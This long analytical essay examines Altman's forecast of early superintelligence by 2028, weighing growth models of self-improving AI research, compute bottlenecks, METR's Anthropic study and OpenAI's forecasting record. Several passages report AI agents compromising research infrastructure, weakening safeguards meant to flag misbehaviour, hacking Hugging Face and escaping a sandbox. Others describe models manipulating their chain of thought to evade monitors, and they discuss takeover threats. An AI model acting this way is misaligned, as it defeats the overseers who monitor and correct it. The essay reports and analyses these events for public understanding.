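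The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases with research effort. If λ were 1, twice the effort would bring twice the progress. With λ at 0.5, it brings only about 1.4 times as much, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the software improves. If β were zero, a constant research staff could improve the software by the same percentage every year. With a positive β, that percentage falls unless the staff grows.

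Now let AI supply the research effort, so that *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* and dividing both sides by *A* gives:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates because better software raises its own growth rate. If the two are equal, software improves at a constant percentage rate. If β is larger, software keeps improving but its growth rate falls, because ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

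How quickly progress accelerates past that threshold depends on the gap between β and λ, because each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't by itself produce an explosion. The table shows how long ten doublings take if λ is 0.6, AI supplies all the effort and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

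| β | λ/β | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 84 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 60 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 45 months |
| 0.3 | 2 | 28 months |

With a ratio of 1.2, self-improvement brings the thousandfold gain only 15 months earlier than steady growth would. With a ratio of 2, the gain comes in under half the time. That is still longer than the two years between Altman's speech and the date he forecast, though "early" superintelligence might need far less than a thousandfold gain.

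### Estimates of the ratio

Nobody knows λ/β for today's language models. Estimating it requires a long record of both research effort and the resulting improvement, and companies keep most of that record secret. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated it for older kinds of software. They got about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program, and about 1.4 for computer vision, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

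Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought made the best-known estimate of this ratio for AI research as a whole in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their median was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they assumed the ratio would fall as software approached its limits. In their simulations, full automation of AI research had about a 60 per cent chance of producing more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of producing more than ten.

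Those probabilities are imprecise because they come from a range whose top is nine times its bottom, and much of that range reflects judgement. The estimates do show that acceleration is a real possibility. The available data don't settle whether ideas will get harder to find too quickly for AI to keep up.

### Are chips for experiments the bottleneck?

The model treats research effort as one quantity, but research uses both labour and chips. Millions of AI researchers would increase the labour but not the number of chips.

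OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives some support to the view that chips would then hold progress back. In his September essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that progress in AI comes mainly from growing computing power. He sees most new algorithms as "discoveries along the path of scaling" and says progress on algorithms tends to go with access to chips. If he is right, AI systems that do research and think much faster would still make discoveries only about as quickly as the supply of chips allowed.

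The main reply is that better software lets researchers do more with the same chips. If a new method halves the processing needed to train a given model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully and stop failing runs sooner. But this helps only if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If a method has to be tested at nearly the size of the newest model, and the newest model keeps growing, a useful experiment will need more and more processing.

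In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and chips at four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If this measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above one, plentiful labour can make up for scarce chips, but if it is near zero, the scarcer input limits progress. Their basic model gave an estimate of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When they accounted for experiments having to keep up with the size of the largest models, the estimate was about zero, which would prevent one.

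So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. I put more weight on the pessimistic conclusion than Davidson does, because the labs keep buying chips as if they were short of them. OpenAI's experiment count has stayed flat, which also supports the pessimistic conclusion, though the data cover only a few months.

### The doubling at Anthropic

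The strongest evidence for Altman's mechanism comes from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research there, reviewing internal data on models, chips and staff and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in chips did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

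METR's central estimate of the acceleration was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the central estimate to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check what caused the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

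The pace of progress can also double for other reasons, and a single good idea from people can look very much like the start of AI self-improvement. Human researchers came up with reasoning models, which reason step by step before answering. After the first ones appeared in September 2024, the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

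If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is a colleague of the METR team but did not work on the study or see the redacted evidence. A model's capability depends on the chips used to train it and the efficiency of its software. If each had supplied half of the growth, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because the chips' contribution would stay the same. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the software speedup.

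She then assumes that labour and chips for experiments matter equally for finding software improvements. In the simplest such model, progress rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labour. She raises her estimate of the labour needed to about ten times, because the easy ideas would be gone after several months at the faster pace. That would be like giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

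That chain of reasoning is sound, but its result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's index. If Claude led 26 per cent of the work and that part took no time, people would have had to do the remaining 74 per cent more than seven times as fast to reach a tenfold speed-up overall. AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, and Claude's share was rising quickly and may have been much higher by October. Even so, a sevenfold speed-up seems a lot for people who still have to read, discuss and decide things. I suspect the true speed-up of labour is lower, and either the doubling is smaller than 1.9 or AI explains less of it.

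Researchers' impressions of their own speed are unreliable evidence. OpenAI's survey implies a gain of about 1.7 times, and Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI should be seeing an acceleration much like Anthropic's, since its models are nearly as good. Naam's comparison gives further reason for doubt, since his ratios imply that in September OpenAI's agents reached 80 per cent success only on real tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Anthropic may simply be further ahead, but it has not released data detailed enough to tell.

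The disagreement matters for Altman's date. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which would be well before February 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that full self-improvement may be less than a year away. Both rightly call the extrapolation naive. It takes one doubling, measured at one company on tasks with clear answers, and assumes that the next will come faster. In the growth model, that can happen only if λ exceeds β and chips don't limit progress, and neither condition is settled.

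### Pachocki's warning

In his essay of 6 September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He expected the systems of the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as recent ones, and "to increasingly drive their own development". He called for "extreme caution" and feared that nobody was ready for the consequences.

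Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reports Pachocki as saying that AI would soon improve itself without human intervention. He is more careful in the essay, where he treats self-improvement as where the present path leads and says the hard part is getting there in a way that keeps people involved.

His warning carries more weight than most because he runs OpenAI's research and is arguing for slowing down, which would cost the company money. But he also says that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Anthropic presumably reasons similarly about OpenAI.

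Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident people are in their monitoring of AI models, a limit that neither formula includes. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, to catch bad intentions. Pachocki reports that this works less and less well because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

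On 20 July, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it moved work on its Astra models into more secure environments. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to those models fell by 59 per cent in the training work OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, so the restrictions mostly redirected research rather than reducing it. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

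According to OpenAI, full recursive self-improvement had not happened by the autumn of 2026. In its September report, the company described the agents' contribution as progress towards it, and said that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" there. OpenAI believed its systems had reached the level of a research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks under direction, and hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI maintained that "humans are still central to AI development".

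OpenAI says it wants to keep people involved even once AI could do without them. In Amdahl's terms, it would be deliberately keeping *p*, the share of the work that AI speeds up, below one. If human decisions took up 5 per cent of the original work, research could go at most 20 times as fast as before, while a competitor that cut them to 1 per cent could go up to 100 times as fast.

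## How the forecast compares with OpenAI's other dates

For almost three years before the New Delhi speech, Altman and OpenAI had been predicting when superintelligence would arrive, with dates ranging from 2028 to 2035. They also forecast nearer milestones, such as working agents, scientific discoveries and automated research, and the dates for several of these have already passed.

| Made in | Forecast or goal | How firmly | Implied date | Outcome by December 2026 |
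|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI exceeds "expert skill level in most domains" | "conceivable" | By May 2033 | Not yet due |
| July 2023 | "Superintelligence" | "could arrive" | By about 2030 | Not yet due |
| July 2023 | Core problems of aligning superintelligence solved | Goal | July 2027 | Not yet due; OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 |
| September 2024 | "Superintelligence" | "possible" | March 2030 to December 2032 | Not yet due |
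| January 2025 | First AI agents "join the workforce" and change companies' output | "may" | 2025 | Partly right |
| June 2025 | Systems that "can figure out novel insights" | "likely" | 2026 | Right |
| June 2025 | Robots that do tasks in the real world | "may" | 2027 | Not yet due |
| September 2025 | "Extraordinarily capable models" | "very surprised" if not | 2030 | Arguably met in mathematics |
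| October 2025 | "Automated AI research intern" | Goal | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| October 2025 | "True automated AI researcher" | Goal | March 2028 | Not yet due; reworded in June 2026 |
| November 2025 | "Very small discoveries" | "expect" | 2026 | Exceeded |
| November 2025 | "More significant discoveries" | "pretty confident" | 2028 and beyond | Arrived in 2026 |
| December 2025 | "Superintelligence" | "almost certain" | December 2035 | Not yet due |
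| February 2026 | "Early versions of true superintelligence" | "may be" | Early 2028 | Not yet due |

### Comparing like with like

The dates for superintelligence are more consistent than they seem, because Altman was surer of some than of others. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), an anniversary essay of 11 December, he called it "almost certain" that OpenAI would build superintelligence within another decade. Ten weeks later, he told the summit that early versions might be two years away. Altman gave no percentages, but someone who put the chance of early superintelligence at, say, 25 per cent by February 2028 and 97 per cent by December 2035 could honestly have made both statements.

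Comparing only the forecasts of what was possible is a fairer test of whether the date moved. In May 2023, OpenAI thought it conceivable that AI would surpass experts in most fields within ten years. Six weeks later, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive "this decade". They were launching a research team, with a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured, to work out how to control such a system. Their date was partly a precaution, since they explained in a footnote that they were unsure how fast the technology would develop and had chosen to prepare for the harder case.

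Altman gave his next date in "The Intelligence Age", an essay of 23 September 2024. He wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days (!)", as *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024) reported the following day. He added in the same sentence that "it may take longer", which Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* quotes. Two thousand days from the essay is 16 March 2030, and three thousand is 10 December 2032. Two years from the New Delhi speech is only 1,244 days after the essay, fewer than most people would call a few thousand.

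The date by which OpenAI thought superintelligence possible moved from 2033 to about 2030, stayed there or moved slightly later in 2024, and then moved earlier, to 2028. In less than three years, the expected wait for superintelligence fell from ten years to two.

The 2030 remark, from an interview with the German newspaper *Die Welt*, is hard to compare with the other dates. Altman said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models "that do things that we ourselves cannot do". The words Fortune (2025) quotes do not include "superintelligence", and a model could meet that description in one narrow field. After the mathematical results of autumn 2026, one could reasonably say that this forecast came true about four years early.

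### Who graded the research intern

OpenAI set two research goals in a livestream on 28 October 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, an AI research intern was to speed up human research significantly by September 2026, and an autonomous AI researcher was to run independent projects by March 2028. Altman wrote afterwards that OpenAI wanted to run such systems on hundreds of thousands of chips and that "we may totally fail at this goal", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports.

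On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is easier to meet than the livestream description, because a system can do the tasks it is given without speeding up research much, for instance if people spend a long time checking its work. The definition also leaves out the hundreds of thousands of chips.

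The word "can" is vague because OpenAI named no success rate. In October, a month after the announcement, its agents completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. That shows they can do such tasks, but few people would be happy with a human intern with that record.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. An AI agent judged from researchers' sessions whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the sessions where the outcome was uncertain. If those were mostly failures, the published success rates are too high. Outsiders cannot repeat the grading because they have neither the sessions nor the agent. OpenAI called its methods preliminary, and it thinks AI companies should have to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement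 in public, although a company that publishes its own figures still chooses what to count.

METR's tests give the claim some independent support, since GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about a working week is longer than "a few days". The weak results on Epoch AI's everyday work don't refute it, because OpenAI promised only well-defined tasks. So OpenAI probably met the goal on time by its own narrow definition. It also mixed the news with caution. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for a slowdown the same weekend.

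### A researcher and a superintelligence in the same spring

March 2028 is two years and a few weeks after the New Delhi speech. OpenAI was therefore aiming to have an automated researcher at about the time Altman thought early superintelligence might arrive. If the automated researcher is supposed to start the takeoff, that leaves almost no time for it to happen.

The two forecasts could be reconciled if OpenAI's AI researcher and Altman's early superintelligence were the same system, but the researcher's description sets a lower standard. ARY News' *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* quotes Pachocki's description of it as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Many competent scientists deliver large projects, so a system could fit that description and still fall well short of outdoing OpenAI's best scientists, which was Altman's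 standard.

The takeoff could also start before OpenAI finishes the researcher. AI already does part of OpenAI's research, and if its share keeps growing, progress could speed up throughout 2027. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) predicted that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". If the takeoff does start early, March 2028 would fall late in the acceleration, and early superintelligence could arrive before then.

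"A couple of years" might also mean as late as the end of 2028, which would allow nine months. The growth model for self-improving software predicts only about a threefold gain in efficiency in that time, even with a ratio of 2 and a first doubling in six months. That would be enough only if the automated researcher was already close to Altman's standard.

The June 2026 post makes the two dates harder to reconcile. Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 OpenAI might have "a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* took this as a retreat from full autonomy. If OpenAI had a system better than its best scientists, it would be strange for AI to do only a fraction of the research. The company might limit the system's use on purpose, since Altman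 and Pachocki also call automating everything dangerous, or it might lack the chips to run enough copies. If neither explanation is right, Altman expected less in June than he had suggested in February. In September, OpenAI again gave March 2028 as the date for an "automated AI researcher", but this time one that could work under human supervision, which is an easier goal.

In 2023, Leike and Sutskever wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use it to solve the control problem by July 2027. They would have needed that machine before the deadline, so by 2025 OpenAI's target for a comparable system had slipped by at least eight months, while its date for superintelligence moved about two years earlier. The 2023 plan left roughly two and a half years between its deadline and the end of the decade. The 2026 dates leave almost no gap, so they are consistent only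 if the step from a capable machine researcher to early superintelligence is very short.

### New evidence or new terms

The simplest explanation for the earlier date is that Altman learned something that changed his mind about how AI will develop. In December 2024, according to Time, he expected AGI to "matter much less" than people thought and superintelligence to come long after it. By February 2026, he expected the gap between the two to be short.

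He also had new evidence. At the payments company Stripe's conference in late April 2026, he said that models had become really good, especially at coding, "starting late last year, very early this year". In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), he attributed this to the models "hitting some threshold". The improvement came between his anniversary essay and the New Delhi speech, which could explain why he sounded so much more urgent in February.

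Later events suggest that he was right to move the date earlier, at least for research. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI had expected only very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a significant discovery, and it came more than a year before 2028. However, around the release of GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's Pachocki had found progress surprisingly slow, though he too promised big leaps ahead.

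But the meanings of the terms also changed. According to Time, OpenAI has historically defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Altman's 2026 standard for superintelligence requires less breadth, because a system that excelled only at research could meet it but would not qualify as AGI under OpenAI's definition.

The term OpenAI prefers has also changed. In January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no date, as VentureBeat (2025) points out, and said the company was turning its attention to superintelligence. Two weeks later, after rumours spread that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, he told fans to lower their expectations, Fortune (2025) reported. Later that year, he called AGI "not a super-useful term", according to Lockwood,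 who collects AI predictions on his website. By September 2026, OpenAI was writing mainly about recursive self-improvement, which the software developer Simon Willison called "their new AGI" in a blog post that month.

"Takeoff" is just as vague. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). At the Stripe event, Collison joked that the singularity had begun on 1 January 2026, and Altman agreed that this was "a reasonable enough guess". The takeoff can't have begun on both dates. A joke on stage is weak evidence, but it suggests that Altman uses the word to describe a feeling of speed more than a defined event.

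Altman also uses "superintelligence" for a very wide range of capabilities. Six days after that June essay, he told an audience of young founders that everyone would have "unimaginable super intelligence" in 10 or 20 years unless something went hugely wrong, according to The Singju Post's transcript. That would be between 2035 and 2045, long after the early superintelligence he forecast for 2028.

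Both explanations therefore seem partly right. The date Altman gave in February was about two years earlier than the dates in forecasts that he and OpenAI had hedged in the same way. But the February forecast was also the first of them to cover only "early versions", and Altman never said how long an early version would take to mature. If it would take two years, the change of wording could account for the whole shift. His remark about a faster takeoff makes that unlikely, but the true change is probably less than two years.

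### Altman's record

In August 2026, Altman admitted to an error in forecasting how quickly the economy would change, but he did not retreat from superintelligence. In the podcast episode "Sam Altman on Building OpenAI & Betting on the Impossible", David Senra asked him about a prediction by Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, that 2026 would be the year every business was up for grabs. Altman doubted it, saying that the economy had a great deal of inertia and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", as The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports.

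The timelines in question were for AI disrupting established companies. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes a longer passage in which Altman says he had expected "much more disruption" very soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. He did not withdraw his forecast about what AI would be able to do. In the same conversation, he said that the smartest models were about as smart as the smartest people and were about to become smarter.

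He had made a similar admission in May, when he told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference that he had expected AI to eliminate far more white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong" (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*). In March, a commentary in Fortune (2026) described him as disappointed with the speed of AI's advancement, but the remark it quotes was about how slowly people were adopting AI.

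Altman had partly corrected this mistake long before he admitted it. In "The Intelligence Age", he wrote that most jobs would change more slowly than most people thought. But a few months later, in "Reflections", he wrote that agents might "materially change the output of companies" in 2025. Agents did arrive that year, but he said the models only became really good around the end of it.

Altman's forecasts have tended to be too early about businesses and jobs, and right or too cautious about research. That record mildly supports his forecast for the research half of his superintelligence standard. It gives less support for the other half, running a company, because that depends on the kind of commercial conditions he has misjudged before.

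Altman's successful forecasts also deserve less weight because they covered only the next year or so, and he sees models long before the public does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about eight months before releasing it, according to the Stripe conversation, so its staff could make some correct predictions about AI just by describing what they already had. Early access helps much less with a two-year forecast. None of the dates for superintelligence has arrived, so there is no record yet of how accurate those forecasts are.

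In OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (April 2026), Altman recalled that OpenAI's researchers began preparing for COVID in early 2020, while a journalist mocked them for putting copper on the door handles. He thought that working on exponential trends had helped them see the pandemic coming, and he now had the same feeling about AI. The researchers were right about the virus, but in 2023, after GPT-4, Altman had also expected a sudden change, and most companies' customers kept buying from them as before.

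## What Altman said the world should do

Altman spent much of his New Delhi speech on how to prepare for superintelligence. He said three beliefs guided OpenAI: AI should be widely available, society needs defences against its misuse, and many people should have a say in how it develops. By December 2026 he had added another belief, that AI should not become too much smarter than people.

### Access, resilience and a say

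According to Digital Watch's transcript, Altman called the "democratization" of AI "the only fair and safe path forward" and said that centralising it in one company or country "could lead to ruin". He claimed that some people wanted "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer". He rejected that trade-off and doubted it was necessary.

He also said that people needed "agency and power" as well as tools and wealth. OpenAI's own products fall short of that, because although a ChatGPT subscriber can use the model for many purposes, OpenAI decides how it behaves, what it costs and when to withdraw it. In *Our principles*, an essay of 26 April, Altman (2026) accepted that access was only part of the answer and that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone.

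Altman used "resilience" to mean defences outside the AI system, such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. He presented them as an addition to technical alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. A laboratory can train only its own models to refuse dangerous requests. In the April essay, he gave the example of using AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure as models get better at hacking.

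Altman argued that many people should have a say because no one can predict much. He listed problems that OpenAI did not know how to think about, such as a superintelligence aligned with a dictator. Such a system would do exactly what the dictator wanted, so better alignment alone would not help.

Altman has never explained how the public would exercise its say. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In New Delhi, Altman said that "we'll probably need superintelligence to help us" work out new forms of governance. If so, the rules for sharing superintelligence would arrive after somebody already owned one. People can also hardly agree to a risk that nobody has explained to them. In a conversation with John Collison of Stripe, Altman conceded that his field had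 not done "a great job of explaining" why the potential downsides were worth it (Cheeky Pint, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, October 2026).

### Iterative deployment

Altman tied all three beliefs to iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing increasingly capable systems in steps. Each release gives people a new tool, shows defenders what they will face, and lets the public form opinions from experience. OpenAI can then fix problems before it releases something stronger.

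The policy dates from 2019, when OpenAI was worried about its text generator GPT-2 and released it in four sizes over nine months. Altman wrote in April that the worry was misplaced but had led OpenAI to one of its most important discoveries. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so its release is a weak test of how the policy would work with a dangerous model.

In February, Altman said that iterative deployment had been "working surprisingly well so far". In early September, he was still fairly positive, telling Axios that AI had gone better than people expected. By then, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue during testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Careful release could not have prevented the hack, because it happened before any release.

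### One large failure or many small ones

Near the end of the speech, Altman gave his main argument for wide access. He said sharing control "means accepting that some things are going to go wrong" so that one thing does not go "mega wrong", by which he meant irreversible totalitarian control. The argument assumes that society can recover from the failures that sharing brings, but might never recover from a single ruler who controlled superintelligence.

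*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) makes the best case for fearing such a ruler. Dean Ball runs OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, but the post gives his own views. He points out that governments have always needed soldiers who obey and workers who pay taxes. A state with autonomous weapons and an automated economy might need neither. People could keep voting and still lose the bargaining power that makes governments listen to them. A dictatorship that needed nobody's cooperation could also last much longer than earlier ones, which often fell when their soldiers changed sides.

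Altman's own example is the hardest test of the other half of the argument. He expected extremely capable biological models to become available as open source, and said they could help people create new pathogens. Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, and its maker cannot take it back. The failure could also be large, since a single release of a contagious pathogen could kill millions of people.

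Suppose one person in a billion would successfully use such a model to start a pandemic. If 800 million people had access, roughly the number who used ChatGPT each week in December 2025 according to Fortune (2025), the chance of at least one doing so would be about 55 per cent. With only 10,000 users, it would be one in 100,000. The rate of misuse is invented, and making a pathogen also takes laboratory skill and equipment. But a tiny risk per user can add up to a large one when hundreds of millions of people have access and any one of them could start a pandemic.

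Altman's defenders can reply that he predicted somebody would release these models, but did not recommend it. If somebody does, restrictions at OpenAI would not stop an attacker. In April, he called for "pathogen-agnostic countermeasures", meaning defences that work whatever the pathogen is, such as good ventilation and masks. Altman and Pachocki argue that spreading power broadly would let more of the world help build such defences. Restricting the models to governments would not make them safe either, because governments can also pursue biological weapons, as the Soviet Union secretly did on an enormous scale.

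The best counterargument is that defence takes much longer than attack. Somebody can download a model in an hour, while improving the ventilation of the world's buildings would take many years. Tight control over one dangerous ability also need not lead to tyranny. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the smallpox virus, and neither country has gained power over everyone else as a result. Ball accepts a version of this argument. He favours wide access but thinks a few serious risks require collective action, "as narrow and modest as possible".

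The case for restriction is stronger for pathogens. Altman's trade-off makes sense for harms that society can absorb, such as fraud and bad advice, but not for the few that could kill millions. A company can give the public a very capable general model and still withhold help with pathogens. This doesn't address the open models Altman expected, and his advice works against them only if the defences are in place before those models are released.

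The choice between shared and concentrated control also assumes that people will hold the power either way. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction, whoever owned it. Chapter 8 of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's book-length essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes ways to prevent anyone from building AGI, and Aguirre has since argued that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If these arguments are right, distributing superintelligence widely would not give people control of it. In New Delhi, Altman mentioned this problem only briefly, as a difficult technical challenge.

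### Steps in a fast takeoff

Altman said iterative deployment is meant to give society time to use each new level of AI, understand it and decide what to do next. The next day, he told Express Adda that takeoff would be faster than he had thought.

Releasing AI in steps makes each change smaller but does not add any time. If AI took five years to go from matching good researchers to far surpassing them, ten releases would come six months apart. If it took six months, they would come every 18 days, and nobody could write a law, retrain a profession or even finish a decent study of one model before the next came out.

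At Express Adda, Altman criticised a large firm for being slow because it planned to prepare for two years and deploy AI in 2028. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can finish grows about a hundredfold in two years, so the firm's strategy would be for AI that no longer mattered much. Hospitals, courts and parliaments are often slower than the firm, sometimes for good reasons.

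The public also sees only what a company releases. If unreleased models speed up research, much of a fast takeoff could happen inside a laboratory before anyone else can adapt.

Iterative deployment can still work in a fast takeoff, but only if developers wait between steps. Altman did not say this in New Delhi, but he came closer in April, when he wrote that society and technology need time to develop together and that OpenAI might sometimes have to work with governments and other laboratories to solve serious problems "before proceeding further".

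### Altman's support for slowing down

On a podcast before September, Altman complained about people so worried about AI's risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", SiliconANGLE reported. He seems to have feared that panic about losing control to AI would lead people to hand control to a few companies.

In early September Altman told Axios that OpenAI would probably be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that on 11 September he said he did not think the industry could "push much further on capabilities" without better ways to monitor and align its models. He also said that a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe was unacceptable.

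The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access for independent evaluators, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). On 13 September he wrote that competition was no excuse for recklessness. He added that pacing did not mean stopping, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止 美国竞争压力再大也不能鲁莽行事* (2026) reports. He also asked Washington for federal rules and help with international coordination. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* (2026) notes that this put him at odds with President Trump, who had rejected a broad slowdown.

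OpenAI's actions partly matched his words. That month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Shelving a finished model protects the public from it, but does not slow research if the company keeps training the next one. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only a month or so longer for an upgrade. OpenAI slowed down more directly in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models. It says it paused "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing.

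There is some evidence on the other side. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI, cites an August report in the Financial Times that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether models had become too dangerous. Other teams can take over this work, but it was an odd time to break up the one that specialised in it.

### Limits on superintelligence

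On 18 November, Altman told The New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that giving up control would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards. Twelve days later they published a joint proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that human empowerment is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

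They proposed that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a laboratory would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This was a big change from February, when Altman had forecast superintelligence without suggesting that there could be too much of it.

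To measure progress, they suggested perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A model that gave two successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would score 4. Its average uncertainty would equal that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

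Perplexity is a precise measure, but a limit based on it would have loopholes. Pachocki, who had proposed it a week earlier, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from letting a model reason at length before it answers. A company could therefore stay within the limit and get much better results by giving the same model more time to think. Faisal notes that OpenAI also calculates its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity also compares models with one another, whereas the proposed limit concerns the gap between models and people. Skill at predicting the next word is a poor guide to how well a person could supervise a superintelligence.

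The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. That could be a serious obstacle, since Pachocki warned in September that newer models were getting harder to monitor. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

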